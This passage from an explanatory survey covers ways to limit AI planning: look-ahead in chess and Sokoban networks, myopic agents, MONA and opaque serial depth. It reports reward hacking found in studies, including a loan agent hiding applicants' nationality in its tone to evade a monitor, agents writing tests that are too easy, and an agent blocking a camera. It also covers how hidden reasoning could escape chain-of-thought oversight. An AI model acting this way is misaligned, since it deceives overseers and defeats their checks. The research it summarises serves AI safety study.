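Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. Both moves had some effect on Leela's choice, but the probe's accuracy fell with distance, and the seventh move (the player's own fourth) seemed to be close to the limit. Cruz also found that when two continuations were about equally good, disrupting the information about the third move of one often made Leela more likely to choose the other, which suggests that the network weighs alternatives. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a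 Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, also found signs that Leela processes several tactical considerations in parallel.

Cruz could not rule out that the network's behavior is sophisticated pattern matching rather than planning. For a cap on search, the distinction matters mainly if pattern matching fails sooner than planning in new situations, since the network picks the same moves either way in familiar ones.

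### Plans in a network that never saw a search

Leela and the transformer both learned from search programs, but experiments with Sokoban suggest that banning search in training as well would not be enough to stop amortised planning. In Sokoban, the player has to push every box onto a target and can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without search, a model of the game or a teacher. Its network has three layers, which run three times for each move, and it keeps a memory from one move to the next.

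The researchers guessed that if the agent planned, it would store its plan square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, which way the agent would next step onto it and which way the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and changed when they ran into an obstacle.

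To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short route and a long one for the agent to walk, and 200 more with two such routes for a box. They added the probes' directions to the network's activations to make the activations represent the long route. When they did this at the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed the box the long way in 80.6%. With random changes of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

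The plans also improved while the agent waited. When the researchers made it wait five steps before its first move, the routes that the probes read from its activations predicted its later actions steadily better. During training, the agent began to benefit from waiting at about the time these representations formed.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* that a probe on a similar agent could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. Making the agent wait six steps raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%, although the benefit shrank slightly beyond sixteen steps. Waiting mostly helped the agent avoid pushing the first box too early.

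They also found that the agent had learned to give itself more time to compute. Early in a level it often walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step carried a small penalty. Its plans improved faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing it to wait for six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new agents that could stand still at a lower penalty than moving, those agents replaced many of the circles with standing still. The network can do only nine layers of computation in sequence per move, and training taught it to compensate by taking more moves, although nobody designed it to do so.

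In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism from the weights. Certain groups of activations, which they call path channels, each stand for a direction. A high value on a square means that a box there should go that way. The network then builds a plan as follows:

1. It marks the first steps of possible routes next to the boxes and targets.
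2. It extends each route a square or so at a time, from both ends.
3. Where a route hits a wall, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Whether this is search depends on the definition. The 2024 work found no sign, at low confidence, that the network compares the values of several complete plans, but the fourth step does choose between rival routes. The 2025 paper describes the network as a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. Its goal also differs slightly from the one its developers rewarded. The reward included a penalty for every step, but the path channels do not represent the length of a route, and the agent favours short routes only because they tend to connect first. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban. However, the original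 proposal to limit search depth relied on keeping planning where people could inspect it, and here ordinary training put both the planning and a slightly different goal into the weights.

### What probes and interventions can establish

A successful probe shows that information is easy to extract from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. In the 2024 Sokoban experiments, the probe for the agent's own movements scored 72 out of 100 on a standard measure of prediction, but when the researchers used it to edit the activations, the agent changed direction as intended only 7% of the time. The probe for box movements scored 86, and edits made with it had the intended effect 49% of the time.

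An intervention tests whether the network uses the information, but a failed intervention is weak evidence that it does not, because the researcher may have changed the wrong activations or too few of them. On a more lenient measure that counted any change of direction as a success, interventions using the old probe for the agent's movements succeeded in 21% of cases, while editing the path channels directly succeeded in 53%. The probe had partly relied on activations that correlated with the plan but did not cause it.

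Results from a successful intervention apply only to the situations tested. Jenner and colleagues chose hard puzzles that Leela solved, and they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

### Checking a ban on search

A ban on search is as easy to verify from the code as a cap on search depth. Apart from the help from Stockfish, all the players above would pass this check. But it would pass both a network that only reacts to the current position and one that has a plan for the next fifty moves.

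Measuring the look-ahead in a network's weights takes a separate research project for each network, and the researchers need to know what a plan would look like. They could work this out fairly easily for chess and Sokoban, where future actions are a few kinds of move on a small board. They have no such short list of actions to probe for in an agent that writes software or runs a business.

A stricter rule might also clear the agent's memory between moves, so that it could not improve a plan by stalling. Taufeeque and colleagues tried something similar. They repeatedly erased what the path channels carried over from earlier moves, which lowered the agent's solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other channels lowered it by only 10.5%. However, the network they tested was already trained and had learned to rely on its memory. Both Sokoban groups also report evidence of plans in a ResNet, an ordinary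 network without memory between moves, so training under such a rule might well recover part of the loss.

### Where the internal look-ahead runs out

A network without search has only a fixed number of layers in which to look ahead before each output. Ruoss and colleagues compared small chess networks that had the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two, so extra layers eventually stopped helping.

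*The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports a tighter limit on simple problems of finding a path through a graph. A transformer with eight layers learned to plan up to three steps ahead within a forward pass but failed abruptly at four. After fine-tuning, much larger open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) reached only four or five. Scale mainly helped them handle more branches, not longer paths. Eight layers may allow far more, since *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a network of k layers that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 33 steps for eight layers. The limit in these experiments may therefore come from training rather than the number of layers, in which case a better training method could raise it.

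In Sokoban, extra time could not make up for every limitation. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to larger ones. It solved long zigzag levels up to 15 squares across but failed from 16 upwards, however long it waited. Once they understood the mechanism, they multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the network solved a level 40 squares across without further training.

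Unfamiliar positions are a more general weakness. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move. They then had it play Chess960, in which the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, and Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king. It nearly always made legal moves, but it did worse against weakened versions of Stockfish than it had in standard chess. In standard chess it was 115 points stronger than Stockfish at skill level 2 out of 20. In Chess960 it was 124 points weaker than that level, and in Horde it ranked below even the weakest opponent.

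On Lichess, where it played humans as well as programs, its rating was about the same in Chess960 (1,571) as in standard chess (1,550). Mészáros and colleagues suspect that this is because humans also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, while Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start. Whether a ban on search puts an agent at a disadvantage in new situations may therefore depend on its opponents, since human overseers may find those situations just as unfamiliar as the agent does.

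A network can play poorly in unusual positions even when its look-ahead still works. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's network would choose after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer had the right move but the final output had a different one. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, which the last layers, which lean towards safe play, had replaced with a quieter move. The tests used by Jenner and colleagues showed the look-ahead working much as usual.

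When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at one layer away from safe play, Leela solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A test of its moves alone would have underestimated what it could solve. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's value estimate was also higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, so a single step of search would nearly always have rejected the wrong move.

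## Agents that plan, or are trained, over a short horizon

The chess and Sokoban players kept a long planning horizon without their search routine, because their training still favoured moves that led to a win or a solved level much later. A designer can also shorten the horizon itself, so that results beyond a certain point don't affect the agent's choices. The designer can do this by making the planner add up rewards only to a fixed step, or by making training adjust each action only for its near-term results. AI researchers call such agents myopic.

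### A planner whose world ends after N steps

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Koen Holtman designs an agent that acts indefinitely but plans in an imagined world that lasts only N steps. Before each action, the agent builds this world from its current state and what it has learned so far. It then chooses an action like a depth-limited planner, but without adding a value function for the last state.

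Holtman claims three safety benefits:

1. The agent never starts a long-term plan in which it invests in a new capability that pays off only after step N. This makes it easier for people to interpret its actions and foresee bad results.
2. Mistakes in the reward function about events that can only happen in the far future have no immediate effect on safety.
3. If the agent and people ever came into open conflict, people could exploit its short-sightedness.

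The first benefit matters most here, since acquiring money, access or computing power is usually an investment. Suppose N is 10, there is no discounting, and the agent can pay 3 now for equipment that returns 5 at step 12. A planner with a longer horizon would count a profit of 2. Holtman's agent counts only the cost, so it doesn't buy the equipment. Small changes to the example give different results:

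| Option | Total reward by step 10 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Pay 3 now, receive 5 at step 12 | −3 | Declines |
| The same, with an added reward of 5 for holding the equipment at step 10 | +2 | Buys |
| Pay 3 now, receive 1 at every step from step 7 onwards | +1 | Buys |
| Gain 1 now, lose 100 at step 12 | +1 | Accepts |

The added reward substitutes for the missing value function. A designer might include it on purpose, because the agent would otherwise neglect useful preparation. It could also be added by accident. If the reward function is based on people's ratings of situations, and people give higher ratings to those in which the agent is well equipped, the agent will prepare for the long term even though none of its calculations go past step 10.

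The horizon limits how long an investment can take to break even, not how long its effects last. The equipment that starts yielding returns at step 7, for example, may give the agent a capability that remains useful for thousands of steps. So may a longer-sighted helper that breaks even within ten steps.

In the first example, the return always comes twelve steps after the purchase, so the agent declines however often it reconsiders. If the return of 5 came on a fixed date instead, that date would fall within the agent's horizon after two steps, and the agent would then buy the equipment if it was still for sale.

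The option that ends in a loss of 100 shows a drawback of Holtman's second benefit. An agent that ignores mistaken views about the far future also ignores correct ones, so it will accept a small gain that leads to a disaster just past its horizon, and someone else has to watch for such disasters.

A short horizon has one clear advantage over a cap on search or computing power, which is that the agent itself has less reason to compensate for it. An agent with a long horizon and a capped search gains from lifting the cap, but an agent that values only the next ten steps gains nothing, by its own measure, from changing its code to value twenty. Compensation for a short horizon is therefore more likely to come from the agent's designers or its training.

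### Capabilities that pay off too late

Designers have good reasons to compensate for a short horizon, as Hassoon and Dredze (2026) found for automated science in *Capability-Gated Planning*. They consider an agent that has to answer a question at the lowest cost. It can make weak measurements straight away, or build instruments that give no information themselves but make a decisive measurement possible. Each instrument requires the previous one.

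Many agents that plan over a short horizon choose the action with the most expected information per unit of cost over the next H steps. Suppose the decisive measurement requires a chain of instruments too long to build within H steps. Building the first instrument then scores the same as an equally costly action that yields no information, and any weak measurement scores higher. The agent therefore never starts the chain. Replanning after every observation doesn't help, because the decisive measurement stays beyond the horizon. Hassoon and Dredze prove that for every fixed horizon, there are problems on which these planners incur an arbitrarily large multiple of the best plan's cost.

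The test used simulated circuits whose inner parts the agent could measure only with the right instruments. Chains had one to four instruments, and horizons ranged from one to five steps, with five circuits for each combination. In every run, the planner reached its goal only if the chain was shorter than the horizon H, which left at least one step for the decisive measurement. The horizon therefore set a sharp limit on what the agent could achieve.

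The paper's own planner, CG-Plan, solved chains of every length tested while comparing only its next actions. For each action, it adds estimates of the cost of building the instruments still needed and of the measurements after that. In a larger test with two instruments in the chain, it found the right answer for all 100 circuits, at an average cost of 9.2. A planner that maximised immediate information used its whole budget of 30 on weak measurements each time and never built an instrument.

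The first estimate made up for the missing horizon. Without it, CG-Plan built no instruments and failed on all 20 circuits. With that estimate alone, it built the right instruments every time but wasted its budget on uninformative measurements, because it had no guidance on which ones to make.

The substitute also takes little computation. CG-Plan compared about eleven options per decision at any chain length. With eleven available actions, each additional step of exhaustive lookahead multiplied the work by nearly twelve, from 135 simulated situations at two steps to 18,661 at four. But CG-Plan needed a correct list of what each instrument requires and makes possible, which the researchers supplied and the short-horizon planner did not use. A general search method based on random simulated runs also found the long route, but it relied on the same list and needed 300 to 3,000 simulated runs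 per decision.

Trying actions at random was a poor replacement for the list. An agent that chose a random action one time in ten, with ten times the usual budget, reached the goal using weak measurements, but at 11 to 19 times CG-Plan's cost. When the researchers made the weak measurements almost useless, the agent failed in all 30 runs, and it built more of the useless instruments when more of them were available.

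Hassoon and Dredze designed these problems to bring out the effect, and they don't claim that real science often contains such long chains. They also assume in their proof that building an instrument gives no information. A tool that is slightly useful from the start would be like the equipment that brings a benefit from step 7, and a short-horizon planner might well build it.

### When selection lengthens the training horizon

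A developer who wants a myopic learner can set the discount factor to zero, so that training counts only the immediate reward. One reason to do this is to stop the agent from changing its environment to make its future work easier. For example, a news recommender could predict people's clicks better by making their interests more predictable.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this setting is enough. In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

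| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so a learner that counts only the current reward should never cooperate. With an ordinary training algorithm, the agents almost always defected, as intended.

The researchers then added population-based training, a common method for tuning learning algorithms. It trains many agents in parallel, and at regular intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and makes small changes to their settings. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward. Yet with large populations and short intervals, cooperation often became dominant, because agents that cooperated regularly had higher scores and so were copied.

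Krueger and colleagues separated two causes. One is that an outer loop may optimise over a longer period than the learners inside it. Cooperation returned when they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximised total reward over several rounds, but not when it maximised reward over only one round. The other cause is that an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so its current reward tends to be higher. This correlation can mislead a learner into cooperating even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs with the discount factor at zero.

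Their remedy was to move the agents between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to whichever agent came next. This brought cooperation back to nearly the original level in most cases, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten agents and the shortest interval. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training improved accuracy but also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained this way caused larger changes than others with the same accuracy.

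Each agent in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable number, so the experiment provides little evidence about how strong the effect would be in a large system. But the mechanism doesn't depend on that training method. A company that trained twenty myopic agents, ran them for a year and kept the most profitable one would also be selecting for long-term results.

### Foresight from an overseer

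The proposals so far try to keep long-term considerations out of the agent. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) reintroduces them from a source that people control. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, designed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to prevent multi-step reward hacking. An agent hacks its reward when it scores well in a way its designers would not want. In the multi-step version, an early action, such as tampering with a test, sets up a later action that earns a high reward, and neither action would earn it alone.

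Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it, so it can discover such a plan even if no human would have thought of it. MONA works as follows:

1. The agent takes one step of the task.
2. The overseer, which can be a person or a model, rates how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without observing what it actually leads to.
3. Training adjusts the agent to increase the immediate reward plus this approval. Rewards from later steps do not count towards the earlier one.

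The agent maximises r(s, a) + A(s, a), where r is the immediate reward and A is the approval for taking action a in state s. This has the same form as a one-step search with a value function at the end, except that the overseer's judgement replaces estimates learned from results. If the approval is exact, one step is enough, as it would be with an exact value function. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value a human expert would go on to achieve from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

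The overseer therefore compensates for the short horizon by design. The safety argument is that a MONA agent gains only from what affects its current reward and approval, whereas an ordinary agent gains from controlling any later state or reward that its action can affect. A MONA agent may still learn to take bad steps that look good to the overseer, but it gains nothing by setting up a later trick unless the overseer approves of the setup.

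Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 language model, and had two steps each. The third was a small grid world.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Tests that were correct but too easy, followed by bad programs | Lower measured reward, but better programs |
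| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the rewritten text | Hid the nationality in the text and used it | Did not use it, and scored about as well as possible without it |
| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera with one block, then pushed both in | Pushed one block in |

Both methods received the same reward for each step, so the difference came from whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps.

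In the loan agent's simulated data, the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitoring model penalised any mention of nationality, and the agent almost never triggered it. Instead, the agent encoded nationality in its tone, which was hard to spot. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably, but for an English applicant with identical finances it wrote that they were "leaving very little disposable income". The monitor made little difference to this behaviour. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still encoded it in the tone.

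The block-pushing task, called Camera Dropbox, also shows how foresight and horizon can replace each other. The researchers varied the number of steps over which training counted rewards and added random errors to the approval. When the approval was inaccurate, a one-step agent often failed the task, and a somewhat longer horizon compensated for the errors. When the horizon was too long, the agent learned to block the camera. Even with large errors in the approval, an intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking, though a developer who could not recognise the hack would have trouble finding that horizon.

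### What a one-step horizon leaves open

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent a trick that fits into one step. In the programming task, for instance, the agent could write a program that looks up the expected answer to each test. The size of a step therefore matters as much as the number of steps, and developers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. This might be a severe restriction for a very capable agent.

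An agent can also start a long-term hack by accident if setting it up happens to earn a high reward within the horizon, as with the equipment that pays for itself early. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than deliberate optimisation, because long-term hacks are hard to find by luck. A shorter horizon can also improve performance. In a decision problem they construct, a one-step agent earns 91, the best possible result, and a two-step agent earns −91, because the option that looks better over two steps turns out badly later.

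Myopic training does not guarantee myopic behaviour either. Language models learn to predict one word or word fragment at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A model that had long-term goals before MONA training might keep them, since MONA only removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would have added. There is some evidence that MONA can undo specific habits, however. When the researchers started Camera Dropbox training with an agent that already blocked the camera, MONA training removed the hack.

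The agent also can't discover good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The standard example is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a mistake, and only later understood that it was brilliant. A human overseer would probably not have approved it, so an agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. In Go this would only be a disadvantage, because the rules define exactly what counts as winning. Where the reward is flawed, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant or may be a hack, and MONA prevents the agent from learning either kind. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, since developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

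### Where the approval comes from

Letting the overseer see results can improve its judgement, but it can also bring the hacking back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, frozen model make a decision from each rewritten application, and based the overseer's approval of the rewrite on that decision. The agent could no longer coordinate with its own later step, so it learned to influence the frozen model instead, again by putting the applicant's nationality into the tone of the text. The frozen model's decisions changed accordingly.

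The researchers rank the possible sources of approval by how much each depends on results. The safest overseer approves only steps that would help it finish the task itself. A less restrictive overseer judges whether the agent's step looks useful, which is usually easier than producing the whole plan. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases. An overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market, but the traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward without reporting the problem. Simulating the results is riskier still, and waiting for the real results and rewarding the agent accordingly is ordinary reinforcement learning.

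*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined approval from a trained model, which any large-scale use would probably need. In the released results of the original neural-network experiment, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA with perfect approval led to no hacking and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and one predicting hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best of these agents never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

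This could mean that imperfect approval is safe but lowers performance, or that the agent had learned very little. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each setting once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Longer training could recover the lost performance, bring the hacking back, or both.

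If MONA works as intended, multi-step plans require the overseer's understanding. A larger model or more training will help the agent carry out plans that the overseer can follow, but training still won't reward plans that the overseer can't follow. The limit weakens as soon as developers let results influence the overseer's approval, and they will be tempted to do so because it usually raises the measured reward.

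### Long tasks from short-horizon systems

Even if myopic training limits each system, developers might combine several systems to do work that takes much longer. One participant in an online discussion of AI risk proposed making this a research goal by choosing a task of a certain length and trying to solve it using only systems optimised over a shorter period. The participant argued that building the shortest-horizon systems that are useful at any given time would not be enough, because the useful horizon may keep growing.

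The discussion also covered whether short-horizon systems could compete. Training over long horizons is inefficient because the learning signal is weaker and there are fewer examples of long tasks, so the most efficient horizon might stay fairly short. But a short-horizon system might need, say, 50% more computing power to match a long-horizon one. That difference is modest, but it might be enough to make nearly everyone choose the long-horizon system unless rules or shared norms discouraged it.

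An agent with a short horizon can make up for a good deal of that limit by performing each step better. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents based on language models, describes how small error rates per step add up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps, any error ruins it, and errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts. At 99.9%, it succeeds in 90%. Training on single steps alone could produce this improvement.

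But real agents don't fail so regularly. The survey discusses Vending-Bench, a test in which language models run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens (words or word fragments). Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop of mistakes and rarely recovered. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to the model's working memory filling up. Training on single steps might not teach a model to get out of such a loop, unless the overseer recognised the loop and rewarded the first steps out of it.

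Dividing the work also creates handovers. *The Horizon Gap* warns that an agent that compresses its history may drop safety instructions that have not mattered for a while, because they seem irrelevant to the task. A chain of short-horizon systems that pass summaries to each other could lose safety instructions in the same way.

Whether the combination stays limited depends on where the long-term plan comes from. Suppose a hundred-day project consists of ten-day tasks. If a person sets the tasks and judges each result as it comes in, the long-term foresight comes from that person, much as in MONA. If the developers instead try many ways of dividing and assigning the work and keep whichever earns the most after a hundred days, they have added an outer loop with a hundred-day horizon, even though no system inside it has trained on more than ten days.

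## Limiting the serial depth between readable steps in language models

An overseer can judge a long plan step by step only if the steps are visible. Language models usually work through hard problems in a chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer, which developers can read to see how a model reached its result. Some researchers want to protect this by limiting how much a model can work out between one readable token and the next. They don't limit how much it writes, so a model that can't finish a calculation silently can finish it in writing. Supporters welcome this substitution because people can check the written work. The limit fails if a wider network, better training or a new architecture makes up for the loss in a way people can't read.

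### Why each token gets a fixed amount of serial work

Adding up 1,000 numbers one after another takes 999 steps. Adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds if all the additions in a round happen at once. The total number of additions is the same, but the serial depth, which is the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each needs the result of the one before, falls from 999 to 10. Not all calculations seem to allow this kind of rearrangement.

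A transformer does a lot of work in parallel but little in sequence. It is a stack of layers, and at each position in the text, a layer combines what the layer below has computed for that position and the earlier ones. Information only moves up the stack during a forward pass, so in a model with 60 layers, a result can depend on at most 60 layers of earlier work, whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000. A longer prompt adds parallel work but very little serial depth.

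After the last layer, the model chooses a token, which becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. In an ordinary transformer, this is the only way back from the top layers to the bottom ones. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can therefore run through 60,000 layers in sequence, but after every 60 layers the result has to be reduced to a single token that people can read.

### Counting the longest unreadable path

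Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this idea into a number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest sequence of operations that passes through no readable intermediate step. They calculate it as follows:

1. Write the network as a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers.
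2. Mark the readable points, which for an ordinary language model are the tokens.
3. Find the longest path between readable points that does not pass through another one.

Strictly, the depth is the length of this path in the shallowest circuit of feasible size that computes the same function. Nobody can search through all possible circuits, so researchers construct one and report its depth as an upper bound. Any error therefore overstates the true depth, which is the safer direction. They count operations rather than layers because "layer" has no exact definition.

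Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- **First hidden layer.** Each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces a negative result with zero. These two operations give a depth of 2.
- **Second hidden layer.** Each unit multiplies four values by weights at the same time (1), adds them in pairs (2), and replaces a negative result with zero (1). The depth is 4.
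- **Output.** The network multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. Doubling each hidden layer to eight units would raise it to 11, because each of the two sums would need one more round. Adding a third hidden layer of four units would raise it to 13.

The same method gives these upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at their maximum text length:

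| Model | Parameters | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the serial depth. Text length matters even less, since doubling it adds 20 to the depth of the largest model.

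Developers can also add parameters without adding depth. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of its network into many "experts" and uses only a few of them for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that calculates depth, with results about 28% higher than their calculations by hand. It calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion parameters, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, which has about 12 billion. A cap on depth would therefore still let developers store far more knowledge in the weights.

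### A definition that developers can apply before training

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest deciding this either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone, or by considering what training rewarded the text for. Both take judgement, and the test requires a finished model.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a stricter rule that a company can apply before it starts training. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

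- The model first learned to produce its outputs at that point by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- The outputs still come from that original vocabulary, with no new symbols whose meaning only the model has learned.
- Developers have not modified the model to treat the outputs as another type of data, such as a code for its internal activations.

They also rule out training that sends corrections backwards through the point, as ordinary training does between layers, because this could turn the outputs into a code that people can't read.

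Their circuits may use any operation that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and may contain at most 10²⁶ operations. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

depth ≈ L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the network) and S is the number of tokens in the context. The logarithms, rounded up, come from adding numbers in pairs.

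| Model | Depth | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 60 layers, width 8,192, context 131,072 | 5,160 | – |
| Eight times the context | 5,340 | 3.5% |
| Twice the width | 5,400 | 4.7% |
| Twice the layers | 10,320 | 100% |

To double the depth through width alone, a developer would need a width of more than 17 billion.

Sheffield and colleagues calculate a depth of 1,954 for Gemma 3 1B. The 22 layers that look back over only the last 512 tokens have a depth of 73 each, the four that look back over the whole context have a depth of 79 each, and choosing the output token adds 32. (The formula gives 1,976.) The 1,954 total is less than half the earlier figure for the same model because one of their operations can do the work of several simpler ones. Depths from different methods are therefore not comparable, and Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report their models'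 depth as a multiple of a public model's.

The measure can raise false alarms. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers, which adds about 12,200 to its depth. This routine has no learned weights and can't reason. Sheffield and colleagues regard its effect on the count as a flaw in their definition.

Serial depth can also miss real changes. Ordinary training never alters it, even if the training makes the chain of thought too garbled to follow. It also stays the same when developers train a model to do several formerly written steps within one forward pass. A cap on depth therefore limits the serial computation available for silent reasoning, but not how well the model uses it.

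### What theory says about replacing depth with width

With unlimited width, a cap on depth would hardly restrict anything. Any function of n bits has a circuit of depth about n, because the circuit can be a lookup table with an entry for each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. Even ten letters of ordinary text take up 80 bits, so the table would need about 10²⁴ entries. Both definitions limit the size of the circuit to rule out such tables.

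Much less is certain about circuits of feasible size:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| A circuit of fixed depth can reproduce one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers, if some of its operations can count | Proved |
| Without operations that count, circuits of fixed depth and feasible size can't tell whether a long string has an odd number of ones much better than by guessing | Proved |
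| Even with operations that count, such circuits can't follow a long series of rotations from a certain set of 60 | Conjectured |
| Planning with uncertain outcomes is at least as hard as any other problem that computers can solve in polynomial time | Proved |
| The hardest of these problems have no circuits that are both shallow and of feasible size | Conjectured |

The first three rows are based on results in *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The rotation task is hard if and only if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a well-known open conjecture in the theory of computation.

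A Markov decision process is a standard model of planning in which each action leads to various states with known probabilities. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that finding the best policy for such a process is complete for P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. A highly parallel method for this problem could be adapted to every other problem in P, so most experts doubt that one exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single forward pass.

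However, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that planning can be done very fast in parallel when the outcome of every action is certain. The basic method starts with a table that records, for every pair of states, whether one action leads from the first to the second. Joining these one-step routes end to end gives all the two-step routes, then the four-step routes, then the eight-step ones, so finding a route of 1,024 steps takes ten rounds. The computation has to be very wide, because a table for a million states has a trillion entries. The graph-searching transformer whose reach grew exponentially with its number of layers shows the same advantage. The method fails when outcomes are uncertain, because the best sixth action then depends on the results of the first five, so a plan is no longer a single route.

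Some planning problems are too hard for any computer to solve efficiently, whatever its serial depth. The 1987 paper had left open how hard it is to find the best policy for a given number of steps when that number is written in binary, so that a horizon of a million steps takes only 20 digits to write. Pérez, Shirmohammadi and their co-authors proved that this problem is complete for exponential time, which means that no method can solve every case in polynomial time, and a longer chain of thought would not get around this.

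All these results concern the hardest cases, exact answers, and inputs that grow without limit. An agent usually needs only a good enough plan for a situation of fixed size. The theory is a reason to expect depth to be hard to replace in general, but a developer can't use it to work out how many steps a model with 60 layers can plan silently.

### A claimed limit of 19 to 31 steps

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) reports that the reasoning of twelve models broke down at depths of about 19 to 31. Guo argues that this point depends only on the number of layers (L) and the width (d), so no amount of fine-tuning can change it much. The fitted formula is 2.74 · ln L · √(ln d). Neither the proof nor the data establishes such a fixed limit, though one would be very useful for safety.

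Guo's claim is about how long a written chain of thought can stay accurate, not about the work within one forward pass. Guo's definition of depth also doesn't match the measurements. It multiplies the number of written steps by the number of layers, so one written step of a 32-layer model would have a depth of 32, already beyond the limit of about 27 that Guo reports for such models.

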